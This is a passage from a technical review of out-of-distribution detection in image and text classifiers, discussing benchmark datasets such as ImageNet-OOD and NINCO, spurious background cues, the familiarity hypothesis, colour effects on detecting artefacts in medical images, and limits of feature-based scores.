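The overall figure of 0.798 corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%. The 22% of known photographs that the network misclassifies would then account for about half of all wrongly ranked pairs. These errors happen because the network has trouble with known objects, so they aren't evidence that unknown objects share cues with known ones.

The scoring rule also affects which datasets a detector accepts. Using a ResNet-50, Dadalto and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis score on the penultimate features accepted 44% of Textures but 97.5% of SUN, a collection of scene photographs. ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, accepted 51% of Textures and only 25% of SUN. Both scores used features from the same kind of network, so the network's reliance on certain cues can't fully explain why the Mahalanobis score accepted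 so many scenes.

### Photographs with new classes and the same look

Most outside datasets differ from ImageNet in both content and appearance, so a detector could reject them for either reason. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to change the class while keeping the look as similar as possible. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because the same people had collected both in the same way. They then removed everything that might count as a known class:

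- They removed the known classes and all broader or narrower ones. "Frozen dessert", for example, can include ice cream, which is a known class.
- They removed all living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains images of cattle but isn't listed above "cattle".
- They removed classes that a network might group with a known class, like the cat in their dog-and-vehicle example.
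- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, which excluded "viola" because it looks like "violin".

After a final check for mislabelled images, the dataset contained 31,807 images from 637 classes. Removing living things made the labels cleaner, but the dataset can't be used to test whether networks confuse unknown animals with known ones that have similar fur.

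Yang and colleagues tested how well nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks distinguish known classes from new ones. The new classes came from ImageNet-OOD. The images of known classes came from ordinary ImageNet photographs and from three datasets that show those classes in an unusual form: ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other damage), ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing each kind of known image from the new classes. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and ViM combines features with logits.

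| Score | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Highest logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| KNN | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

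Each of these detectors scored sketches of known objects as less familiar, on average, than photographs of unknown ones. KNN did so in 74% of pairs. MSP, the oldest score, was the least sensitive to changes in appearance.

On OpenImage-O, an earlier dataset of new classes from a different source, the newer scores ViM and energy had AUROCs 4.3 and 3.0 percentage points higher than MSP's. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and energy's shrank to 0.1 points. Yang and colleagues noticed that ViM tends to reject images that look like textures, which are more common in OpenImage-O, so ViM's advantage on that dataset probably came partly from detecting an unusual appearance.

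Yang and colleagues compared groups of renditions and new-class photographs that were similarly far from ImageNet, with scores from a ResNet-50. They measured each image's distance from the most similar ImageNet photograph, using a separate network trained without labels on other images. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions more easily than new classes at similar distances. For energy, the fitted AUROC at zero distance was about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes. The difference for MSP was not statistically significant. The comparison depends on how well the separate network measures similarity, but it makes distance from ImageNet a less likely explanation for why renditions are easier to detect.

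Yang and colleagues also show the effect in a single photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. The zoomed image still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD on MSP, but only 83.7% on energy, 61.6% on ViM and 61.4% on ReAct.

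### Detectors on untrained networks

Part of this sensitivity to appearance may not come from training. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so they argue that a well-behaved detector should score every image as equally familiar, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

The detectors scored strongly blurred ImageNet photographs as less familiar than the originals (AUROCs above 0.5), but very noisy ones as more familiar (AUROCs below 0.5). They also tended to score renditions as more familiar. Yang and colleagues found similar biases in two other convolutional architectures, although ViM was an exception in one of them.

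A plausible reason is that noise adds local contrast and blur removes it, which changes the size of a network's activations even when its weights are random. Failing this check isn't very surprising, because most calculations on an image would give somewhat different results for blurred and noisy versions. But the failure shows that a detector can respond to low-level properties without any preference for simple cues, since these networks had never learned to use any cue.

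However, this bias can't fully explain how detectors behave on trained networks. Renditions looked more familiar than ordinary photographs on untrained networks, but much less familiar on trained ones.

### How false alarms and missed classes go together

A detector that responds strongly to appearance and weakly to class will reject known objects that look unusual and accept unknown objects that look ordinary. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

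Suppose a familiarity score averages 0 for ordinary photographs of known classes, −1 for ordinary photographs of new classes and −3 for sketches of known classes. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −1.64 accepts 95% of the known-class photographs and 74% of the new-class photographs, but rejects 91% of the sketches. Raising the threshold to −0.33 rejects 75% of the new-class photographs, but also 37% of the known-class photographs and nearly all the sketches.

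Yang and colleagues did this calculation with real images. They set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many *correctly classified* images of known classes the detector rejected as well:

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |
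| KNN | 58% | 92% | 83% |

These errors fit Dietterich and Guyer's proposal that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones. A drawing of a dog has no fur, so features that normally respond to fur would respond only weakly. A photograph of an unknown appliance may have all the colours, edges and materials of a known one.

But the detectors rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly, so these images still had enough cues for the right label even though their familiarity scores had fallen. A low score may only mean that the image contained fewer of the usual cues, so it doesn't show that the network failed to recognise the object.

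### Outside images that contain known classes

Accepting an "outside" image is an error only if the image doesn't show a known class, which isn't always clear. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores performed at about chance on the class "striped" in the Textures dataset. A ResNet-50 was often very confident about these images. Dadalto and colleagues point out that ImageNet includes zebras, tigers and tiger cats, which weakens these results as evidence that networks rely on texture. A close-up of a zebra's coat could count as a zebra, though accepting a striped shirt would still be an error.

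ImageNet also has a "honeycomb" class, and Textures has a "honeycombed" one. Dadalto and colleagues report that the energy score wrongly accepted 108 of the 120 honeycombed images, some of which showed real honeycombs and others artificial patterns. Their multi-layer score accepted only 20, including some real honeycombs that it arguably should accept. It also accepted only 16 of the 120 striped images. If nearly all of these showed zebras and tigers, a good detector would have accepted more of them. So overlapping labels probably explain only some of the acceptances, and the network as a whole can carry information about unfamiliar patterns that isn't apparent from the logits.

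The same problem affects datasets that researchers built for ImageNet classifiers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a set of images that networks consistently misclassify as known classes with high confidence. But Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", even though "dough" is a known class. They also found a species of agaric mushroom in the Species dataset, although "agaric" is an ImageNet class.

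Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, in *In or Out?* (2023), addressed the problem by building a dataset and checking every image themselves. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images from 64 classes. About half of the classes come from Species, and the others include foods, places and objects. They also cleaned samples of 400 images from each of eleven existing test datasets. Of these 4,400 images, 2,715 (about 62%) remained. Some of the discarded images may have been ambiguous rather than clearly of a known class, but error rates on the original datasets are hard to interpret if so many images are in doubt.

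Several cases still count as errors after this kind of cleaning:

- The house numbers in SVHN don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so accepting 60% of them with MSP is a real failure.
- ImageNet-OOD excludes known classes by design, and a ResNet-50 with MSP still accepted 77% of it. Difficult known photographs explain some of this, but mislabelled outside images probably explain very little.
- The honeycombed and striped images are mixed cases. Someone would have to separate the real honeycombs and animal coats from the other patterns before counting the errors.
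- CIFAR-100 is also a mixed case, because it is debatable whether a CIFAR-10 classifier should reject a pickup truck.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have similar purposes, but neither can fully replace the other. NINCO includes many species of plants and animals, which ImageNet-OOD lacks. However, NINCO's images come from sources other than ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues note that they may therefore differ from ImageNet in subtle ways that a detector can pick up.

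### A text classifier that accepts other datasets

Detectors for text classifiers can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART classified 96.3% of Multi-NLI's test examples correctly.

The first outside dataset was SNLI, which uses the same three labels but takes its sentences from image captions. Four logit-based scores had FPR95s between 0.950 and 0.957, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known examples, they also accepted about 95% of the outside ones and didn't distinguish between the two. But SNLI contains no new classes, so accepting its examples is useful if BART labels them correctly, much like accepting a sketch of a dog.

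The other dataset, QNLI, is a better test of unfamiliar content because its examples come from a question-answering task based on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 above 0.92, but their table lists values from 0.826 to 0.884. Even by the table's figures, the detector accepted more than four fifths of the examples.

A text classifier might rely on surface wording, such as words that appear in both sentences, as a low-level cue comparable to texture. Shared words could then make a question and a Wikipedia sentence look like a familiar pair. Li and colleagues didn't change the wording of the examples, though, so their results can't show whether wording caused the high scores. The three tasks also have a similar structure, and BART may have accepted the outside examples because it could apply what it had learned about how sentences relate.

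### Several possible causes for one acceptance rate

It can be just as unclear why a detector accepts an outside image when the image's class is obviously new. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small and very old convolutional network, to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck" with high confidence. Its confidence scores for dogs had nearly the same distribution as those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

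One possible cause is that dogs and trucks share some low-level property in these photographs, such as a colour or the amount of background. The network could also have learned a more complex feature that happens to respond to both. Or, because there are only two classes, it could have learned to recognise automobiles and label everything else "truck", which wouldn't require a feature shared by dogs and trucks.

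For example, suppose the network has one feature, $a$, which is 1 for automobiles and 0 for images without any sign of an automobile. Let the difference between the two logits be

$$z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{automobile}} = 4 - 8a$$

The network then labels both automobiles and trucks correctly with a probability of 98%. A dog, like a truck, has $a = 0$, so the network labels it a truck with the same probability. No detector that uses this feature could distinguish the dog from a truck, even if the dog had none of a truck's colours, textures or shapes.

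## Experiments that change one cue and measure the detector

A network may label a dog "truck" for several reasons, and telling them apart requires an experiment that changes only one cue. Some researchers changed how well a cue predicts the label during training, then tested the detector on the same out-of-distribution images. Others changed the cue in the test images. The results seem contradictory at first.

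### Backgrounds without birds

Ming, Yin and Li took the first approach in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. They varied $r$, the share of waterbirds shown on water and of landbirds shown on land. The background doesn't help predict the type of bird when $r = 0.5$, but guessing from the background alone would be right 90% of the time when $r = 0.9$.

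They trained ResNet-18s at three values of $r$, with four runs each, and scored outside images with the energy score. Some of these images showed land or water without any bird, so they kept the background cue and lacked the class cue. The others had neither. They came from SVHN and from two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. These are the FPR95s, with AUROCs in brackets:

| Outside images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
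|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9% (0.885) | 74.2% (0.810) | 74.4% (0.798) |
| iSUN | 19.7% (0.919) | 43.2% (0.918) | 57.4% (0.825) |
| LSUN | 22.6% (0.908) | 43.3% (0.901) | 52.7% (0.846) |
| SVHN | 15.3% (0.957) | 25.5% (0.956) | 43.9% (0.933) |

Detection got worse on every dataset as the background became more predictive of the label. The networks also labelled most bird-free scenes according to the background, calling 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". A network that ignored backgrounds would have called water and land scenes "waterbird" about equally often.

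The acceptance rates are weaker evidence than the labels. The detector accepted 60% of the bird-free scenes even when the background didn't predict the label, so most of the 74% at $r = 0.9$ can't be due to the correlation. The rise of 14.5 points could also be partly due to chance, since there were only four runs per setting and the standard deviations were above 12 points.

The rise was larger on the unrelated images too. A shared background can't explain this, since a house number, for example, has no water behind it. The threshold may have moved instead. If a network relies on backgrounds, a waterbird on land gets a low score because the bird and the background conflict. The threshold then has to drop to keep accepting 95% of known images. The AUROCs are consistent with this explanation. Between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.7$ they hardly changed for the three unrelated datasets, while the FPR95s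 rose by 10 to 24 points. For the bird-free scenes the AUROC fell by 7.6 points over the same interval, so those scenes did come to look more familiar relative to known images in general. At $r = 0.9$ this contrast is gone, because the AUROC for iSUN has fallen about as far.

Ming and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, where the task was to tell grey hair from other hair. In the training set, 83% of the people with grey hair were men. The out-of-distribution images that shared this cue showed bald men, who have no hair to classify. The networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair", and the detector accepted 71% of them as in-distribution, compared with 6% to 19% of the unrelated images. But the photographs of bald men also resemble the training images in face, pose and photographic style, so gender is only one of many reasons the detector might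 have accepted them.

### What the features recover

The same experiments compared several scores on the same kind of network. The table gives the FPR95 for out-of-distribution images with the training set's spurious cue, then for those without it. The Waterbirds networks had $r = 0.7$.

| Training data | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.7% / 47.5% | 77.3% / 34.1% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 69.4% / 0.8% |
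| CelebA | 83.7% / 22.6% | 81.1% / 11.5% | 71.3% / 13.9% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Coloured MNIST digits | 43.0% / 3.2% | 38.1% / 1.9% | 30.5% / 7.7% | 15.0% / 0.04% |

On Waterbirds, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score nearly eliminated errors on unrelated images but reduced errors on bird-free scenes by only 5 points. The features clearly contain information about house numbers that the class probabilities lose. They seem to contain much less information about whether a bird is present, or the bird's absence is too small a change to stand out. Kirichenko and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible, because their Waterbirds networks had learned features for birds. On coloured digits, however, the Mahalanobis score also caught most of the images that shared the cue.

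In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested a detector that scores only the object. A segmentation network assigns every pixel either to a known class or to the background, and the score is the average top probability over the pixels assigned to a class. This detector detected 99% of the bird-free scenes, compared with 23% to 42% for the existing methods, and 74% of the bald men, compared with 16% to 29%.

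One would expect this improvement if backgrounds were causing the errors, but the comparison changes more than the cue. A segmentation network also learns from labels for individual pixels and has a "background" category, whereas an ordinary classifier has to label an empty lake as either a waterbird or a landbird.

### How confident a background can make a classifier

Ming and colleagues also prove that an image with no class cue can produce any level of confidence. Their model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two groups of features:

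$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim N(y\mu_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ describe the bird and behave the same way in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$ describe the background, and their means and variances differ between environments, such as the locations of the photographs.

Requiring a classifier to be optimal in every environment at once doesn't guarantee that it ignores the background. If there are no more environments than background features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some direction $p$ has the same ratio $\beta = p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2 > 0$ in every environment. The best weight on that direction is then $2\beta$ in all of them, so a classifier that uses it can meet the requirement. If the classes are equally common and the background direction separates them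 more cleanly than the bird does, a classifier that uses only the background makes fewer errors than one that uses only the bird.

Now take an outside image whose object has no component along $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The bird's contribution to the logit is zero and the probability of class $+1$ is

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2\beta\,p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta})}}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of training images in that class. To reach a confidence $c$, the background only needs the value

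$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}$$

With equally common classes and $\beta = 1$, 99% confidence requires a value of 2.3 along this direction. Suppose the backgrounds of that class average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A typical background then gives 88% confidence, and only about a tenth of backgrounds give at least 99%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, $\beta$ rises to 4, and a typical background alone gives 99.97%.

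The theorem guarantees that such images exist but not that they are common. It follows fairly directly from the classifier being linear, because any cue with a non-zero weight, including a semantic one, can push the logit arbitrarily high if its value is large enough. Known images usually get the bird's contribution as well as the background's, so on average they still score higher than the background alone. An extreme background would also lie far from the class mean, where a Mahalanobis score could catch it, as with the brake light in the fruit classifier. The theorem is therefore most worrying when ordinary backgrounds are enough to produce a high logit.

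### Missing familiar features

A detector may accept an unknown object even without any spurious correlation, because of how it computes familiarity. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis concerns detectors that score an input by its highest logit. Many of a network's features are positive when a pattern is present and zero when it is absent. An unknown object usually activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so its highest logit is lower. New patterns in the image affect the logits only if they activate an existing feature.

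Dietterich and Guyer first checked whether unknown objects activate fewer features. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a value of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about six.

They then looked for the features responsible for low scores. They trained a network on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object, together with related ImageNet photographs. They blurred only the object to find which features depended on it. They counted a feature as familiar for a class if blurring usually weakened it and it had a positive weight for that class. In 857 photographs of seven unknown classes, familiar features accounted for nearly all the variation in the highest logit. In the photograph with the lowest score, these features accounted for about 83% of the shortfall compared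 with an average known image.

This is good evidence that missing features lower the score, but it doesn't show what kind of features they are, because blurring an object removes both its texture and its internal shape.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions, all of which held:

1. The highest logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis score, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
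2. Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
3. Training on more classes should help, because the network learns more informative features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 other classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

Some of these predictions are better tests than others. A detector that responded to novelty could also flag a blurred object, since a blurred patch in a sharp photograph is itself unusual. The first result is the opposite of the one on Waterbirds, where the Mahalanobis score did much better on unrelated images. The difference probably comes from the out-of-distribution images. Dietterich and Guyer took their unknown classes from the same collections as the known ones, so the photographs differed mainly in what they showed, whereas images of house numbers differ from bird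 photographs in almost every respect.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector should accept an image that shows a known object next to an unknown one, because the known object supplies all the familiar features. The detector should also be easy to fool deliberately. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed on one dataset that small pixel changes easily raise the highest logit of an unknown object. However, applying the same kind of change to both known and unknown images largely preserved their ranking.

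### Red ink and black ink

Medical photographs often combine a known object with something new. For example, a doctor may have drawn on the skin next to a mole or placed a colour chart beside it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the colour of such an addition affects how easily a detector flags it.

They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which viewers counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many viewers did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. In later experiments, people noticed an unexpected object more often when it resembled what they were watching.

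Anthony and colleagues trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The average lesion was reddish brown. They tested 40 detection methods, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on photographs with ink or a colour chart. They also tested networks for chest X-rays and for defects in pills and metal nuts. Altogether they used seven benchmarks, three network architectures and 11,355 images whose artefacts they had sorted by colour.

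With a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. It was 0.770 for red ink and 0.636 for green, purple and black ink combined. Most other methods also detected artefacts better when the colour was similar to the lesions'. For dissimilar colours, the AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for methods that use hidden features and 1.5 points lower for methods based mainly on the network's output.

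Red charts might differ from black ones in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the same charts and tested them again. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, and turning the other charts lesion-coloured raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. In both tests, the charts were therefore slightly easier to detect when they were lesion-coloured.

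The chest X-rays provide better evidence that the effect depends on what the network learned. The networks were trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. Anthony and colleagues added a small square, covering 1% of the image, at a random position. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest square to the darkest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, the score detected dark squares better, and its AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest square to the brightest. The squares covered the same range of brightness both times, so brightness alone can't explain the reversal.

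The ink results need more caution because only 22 photographs had red ink and no other colour, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. Training each network 25 times shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky network, but the sample of red-ink photographs is still small. In some layers, red ink was also no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues report the layer that worked best for each group of artefacts, which nobody could choose in advance for an unknown artefact.

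Similarity in colour isn't always a convincing explanation either. On metal nuts, the average colours of the black and blue inks were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts, at 40.9 and 45.1 (each colour channel runs from 0 to 255). Yet a nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.71 for one ink and 0.37 for the other, though there were only eight images of each.

### Why a score might overlook black ink

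Anthony and colleagues propose that differences in colour move the features along directions in which ordinary images vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight, because a shift of size $d$ along a direction with variance $\lambda$ adds $d^2/\lambda$ to the squared distance. A shift of 3 where the variance is 9 adds 1, while a shift of 1 where the variance is 0.1 adds 10. A large change in colour could therefore count for less than a small change in something that varies little.

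To test this, they used principal component analysis, which splits the features into orthogonal directions ordered by variance. For each direction, they measured how well it separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47).

This could explain why the score fails to detect black ink, but not why it detects red ink. Suppose both inks shift the features along the same direction, in which the features have a variance of 9, and black shifts them by 3 and red by 1. Black ink then adds 1 to the squared distance and red ink adds 0.11, so black still looks less familiar. For red to look less familiar than black, it must also shift the features in a direction that the score weights more heavily, and the correlation doesn't show that it does.

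### Two attempts to close the gap

If the gap arises because the network depends on particular colours, varying the colours during training might reduce it. Anthony and colleagues tried this with colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images. These are the AUROCs for red ink, then for the dissimilar inks:

| Score | No jitter | Light jitter | Heavy jitter |
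|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 / 0.636 | 0.856 / 0.709 | 0.873 / 0.752 |
| MSP | 0.698 / 0.687 | 0.635 / 0.718 | 0.584 / 0.717 |

Jitter improved the Mahalanobis score for all the inks, but most of the gap remained. With MSP, red ink became harder to detect than the other colours. Heavy jitter lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary lesions by 5.5 percentage points.

The second attempt worked better. Anthony and colleagues found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours and removed them from the features. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new features are

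$$h_\perp(x) = (I - UU^\top)\,h(x)$$

They used colour charts to choose which directions to remove, then tested the detector on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for dissimilar inks but barely changed for red ink, from 0.770 to 0.775. Removing colour information therefore made the detector better at noticing black ink, which supports the idea that those directions were interfering with detection.

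The method is sensitive to the number of directions removed. Removing only two raised the AUROC for dissimilar inks to 0.670, and removing twenty lowered it to 0.470, worse than chance. The method also made XOOD-M, one of the five detection methods tested, worse on all the inks. It requires examples of artefacts sorted by colour, so it may not help with unexpected kinds of artefact.

### When a shared cue makes an image easier to catch

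Red ink was easier to detect than black ink with a network trained on reddish lesions. The opposite should happen if detectors accept unfamiliar inputs because those inputs share cues with known classes. The results also seem to conflict with the "familiarity trap" described in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024), in which a network confidently mistakes new classes for the known ones they closely resemble.

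A bird-free lake image lacks the object that defines the class, so the detector has to detect that the bird is missing even though the water supplies a normal amount of the cue that the network uses. A photograph with ink still shows the lesion, and red ink may supply more of the cue its network uses than a normal photograph contains.

The fruit classifier, which only measures how far red outweighs green, shows how this could work. A fire engine with $r = 1$ is exactly as red as an average strawberry, so every score accepts it. If a red sticker on a real strawberry raises $r$ to 1.6, the Mahalanobis score falls from 0 to −9, because strawberries are rarely that red. If a black sticker lowers $r$ to 0.9, the score falls only to −0.25. A shared cue can therefore lead the detector to accept an unfamiliar image when the cue's value is normal and to reject it when the value is excessive.

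This would also fit the X-ray results, since a network trained on bright hearts might respond to a bright square as additional heart. It would also explain why the effect is larger for methods that use features. The red sticker raises the strawberry's MSP from 0.98 to 0.998, so a detector based on MSP would rate the image as more in-distribution. The strawberry example does not generalise to the actual tests without jitter, where MSP was still slightly better at detecting red ink than the other colours.

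None of these studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test could compare lesion-coloured ink drawn next to a lesion with the same ink on skin without a lesion. If the explanation is right, a feature-based detector should flag the first as out-of-distribution and often accept the second.

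## What a classifier's features can reveal about an unfamiliar input

The Waterbirds experiments did not establish why the Mahalanobis score missed so many bird-free scenes. Either the network's features contained no information about the bird's absence, or they did and the score failed to detect it. A better score can help only in the second case.

### Identical features, identical scores

Li and colleagues point out that if a known and an unknown image have the same penultimate features, no feature-based or logit-based score can distinguish them. Exact matches are rare, but the features of two groups of images can overlap. The best possible detector would rank each input by how much more common its features are among ID inputs than among OOD inputs. If the network had only one feature, normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart, even this detector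 would have an AUROC of only 0.76.

Overlap is likely because training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, notes that a classifier needs little information. Naming one of $k$ classes takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for ten classes and 10 bits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A network could discard everything else about an image and still classify it perfectly. The experiments that decoded unused cues showed that real networks keep more than this, but how much more has to be measured.

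### Differences that a score misses

A detector can also fail when the features do differ. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits through a single linear layer. The features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unknown object's features differ from a known object's only in these directions, MSP and energy give both objects the same score.

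The Mahalanobis score uses all the features, so ordinary variation across them can hide a real difference. Suppose the features are independent with a variance of 1, and an unknown input differs from a known class by 5 standard deviations in a single feature. This adds 25 to the squared distance. For known inputs with $d$ features, the squared distance averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$.

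- With 2 features, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the extra 25 is obvious. The AUROC is 0.999.
- With 2,048 features, the average is 2,048 and the standard deviation is 64, so the extra 25 is well within the normal variation. The AUROC falls to about 0.61.

In both cases, the network has learned a feature that reveals that the object is unknown. The detector fails in the larger network because it has no way to pick out that feature from the 2,048 available.

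### High confidence far from the training data

A detector based on class probabilities can accept even an input whose features are extremely unusual. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in almost every direction away from the data.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. In region $l$, the logits are

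$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the product eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1. For example, if a classifier has two classes and their logits differ by $0.1\alpha$, the top probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

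This argument applies whichever cues the network uses. A network that relied only on the shapes of objects would be just as confident far from its training data, so high confidence on an unfamiliar input doesn't by itself show that a network relies on low-level cues.

However, the theorem has little bearing on ordinary photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that inputs with a bounded range, which pixel values have, can't reach arbitrarily high confidence. A photograph of a dog is also not another image with its pixel values multiplied by a huge factor. And since the logits are a linear function of the features, the gap between logits can grow without limit only if the features do too, in which case the Mahalanobis score would eventually reject the input.

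### A detector with access to the answers

To measure how well the features distinguish ID from OOD inputs, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the two using labelled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. They tested the oracle on new examples from the same datasets. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and the OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist.

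The oracle made errors on the harder datasets despite this advantage. Li and colleagues call this error, measured as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible. They say no feature-based method can detect the inputs that cause it, because their features are indistinguishable from those of known images.

This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a non-linear one would find. In the fruit classifier, strawberries average $r = 1$ and limes $r = -1$. Suppose grey pigeons average $r = 0$ and all three groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. A linear classifier can only rank the inputs by $r$, which puts the pigeons between the two fruits and gives an AUROC of 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates pigeons from fruit almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The Mahalanobis score is non-linear too, so an ordinary detector could in principle beat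 this oracle.

Li and colleagues' figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the most error the features could cause. They may cause much less, although a linear classifier with thousands of features is far more flexible than one with a single feature.

The oracle is trained on labelled examples, and it could succeed by learning to recognise a dataset's style instead of its unfamiliar classes, because the photographs in Textures and iNaturalist come from different sources than ImageNet's. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's.

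### Splitting up the error

Li and colleagues also computed the Mahalanobis score on a subset of directions, again using the OOD images to choose them. They applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions with the most variance, whichever number gave the best AUROC. Comparing the results splits the error into parts.

Suppose the oracle has an AUROC of 0.90, and the Mahalanobis score has 0.85 on the selected directions and 0.72 on all of them. The total error of 0.28 then consists of:

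- $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$ from features that the oracle can't tell apart.
- $0.85 - 0.72 = 0.13$ from irrelevant directions that interfere with the distance.
- $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$ from other weaknesses of the Mahalanobis score.

If a non-linear oracle reached 0.96, the error from indistinguishable features would shrink to 0.04 and the error from other weaknesses would grow to 0.11. The 0.13 doesn't depend on the oracle, so it would stay the same. It could still be too low, because the directions with the most variance don't necessarily best separate known from unknown inputs.

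In the real networks, selecting directions improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. A large part of the score's error therefore occurred because the distance measure didn't use information that the features contained.

But the useful directions depend on the OOD dataset. For the smaller vision transformer, Li and colleagues chose 32 directions using ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. These improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the directions in advance therefore requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

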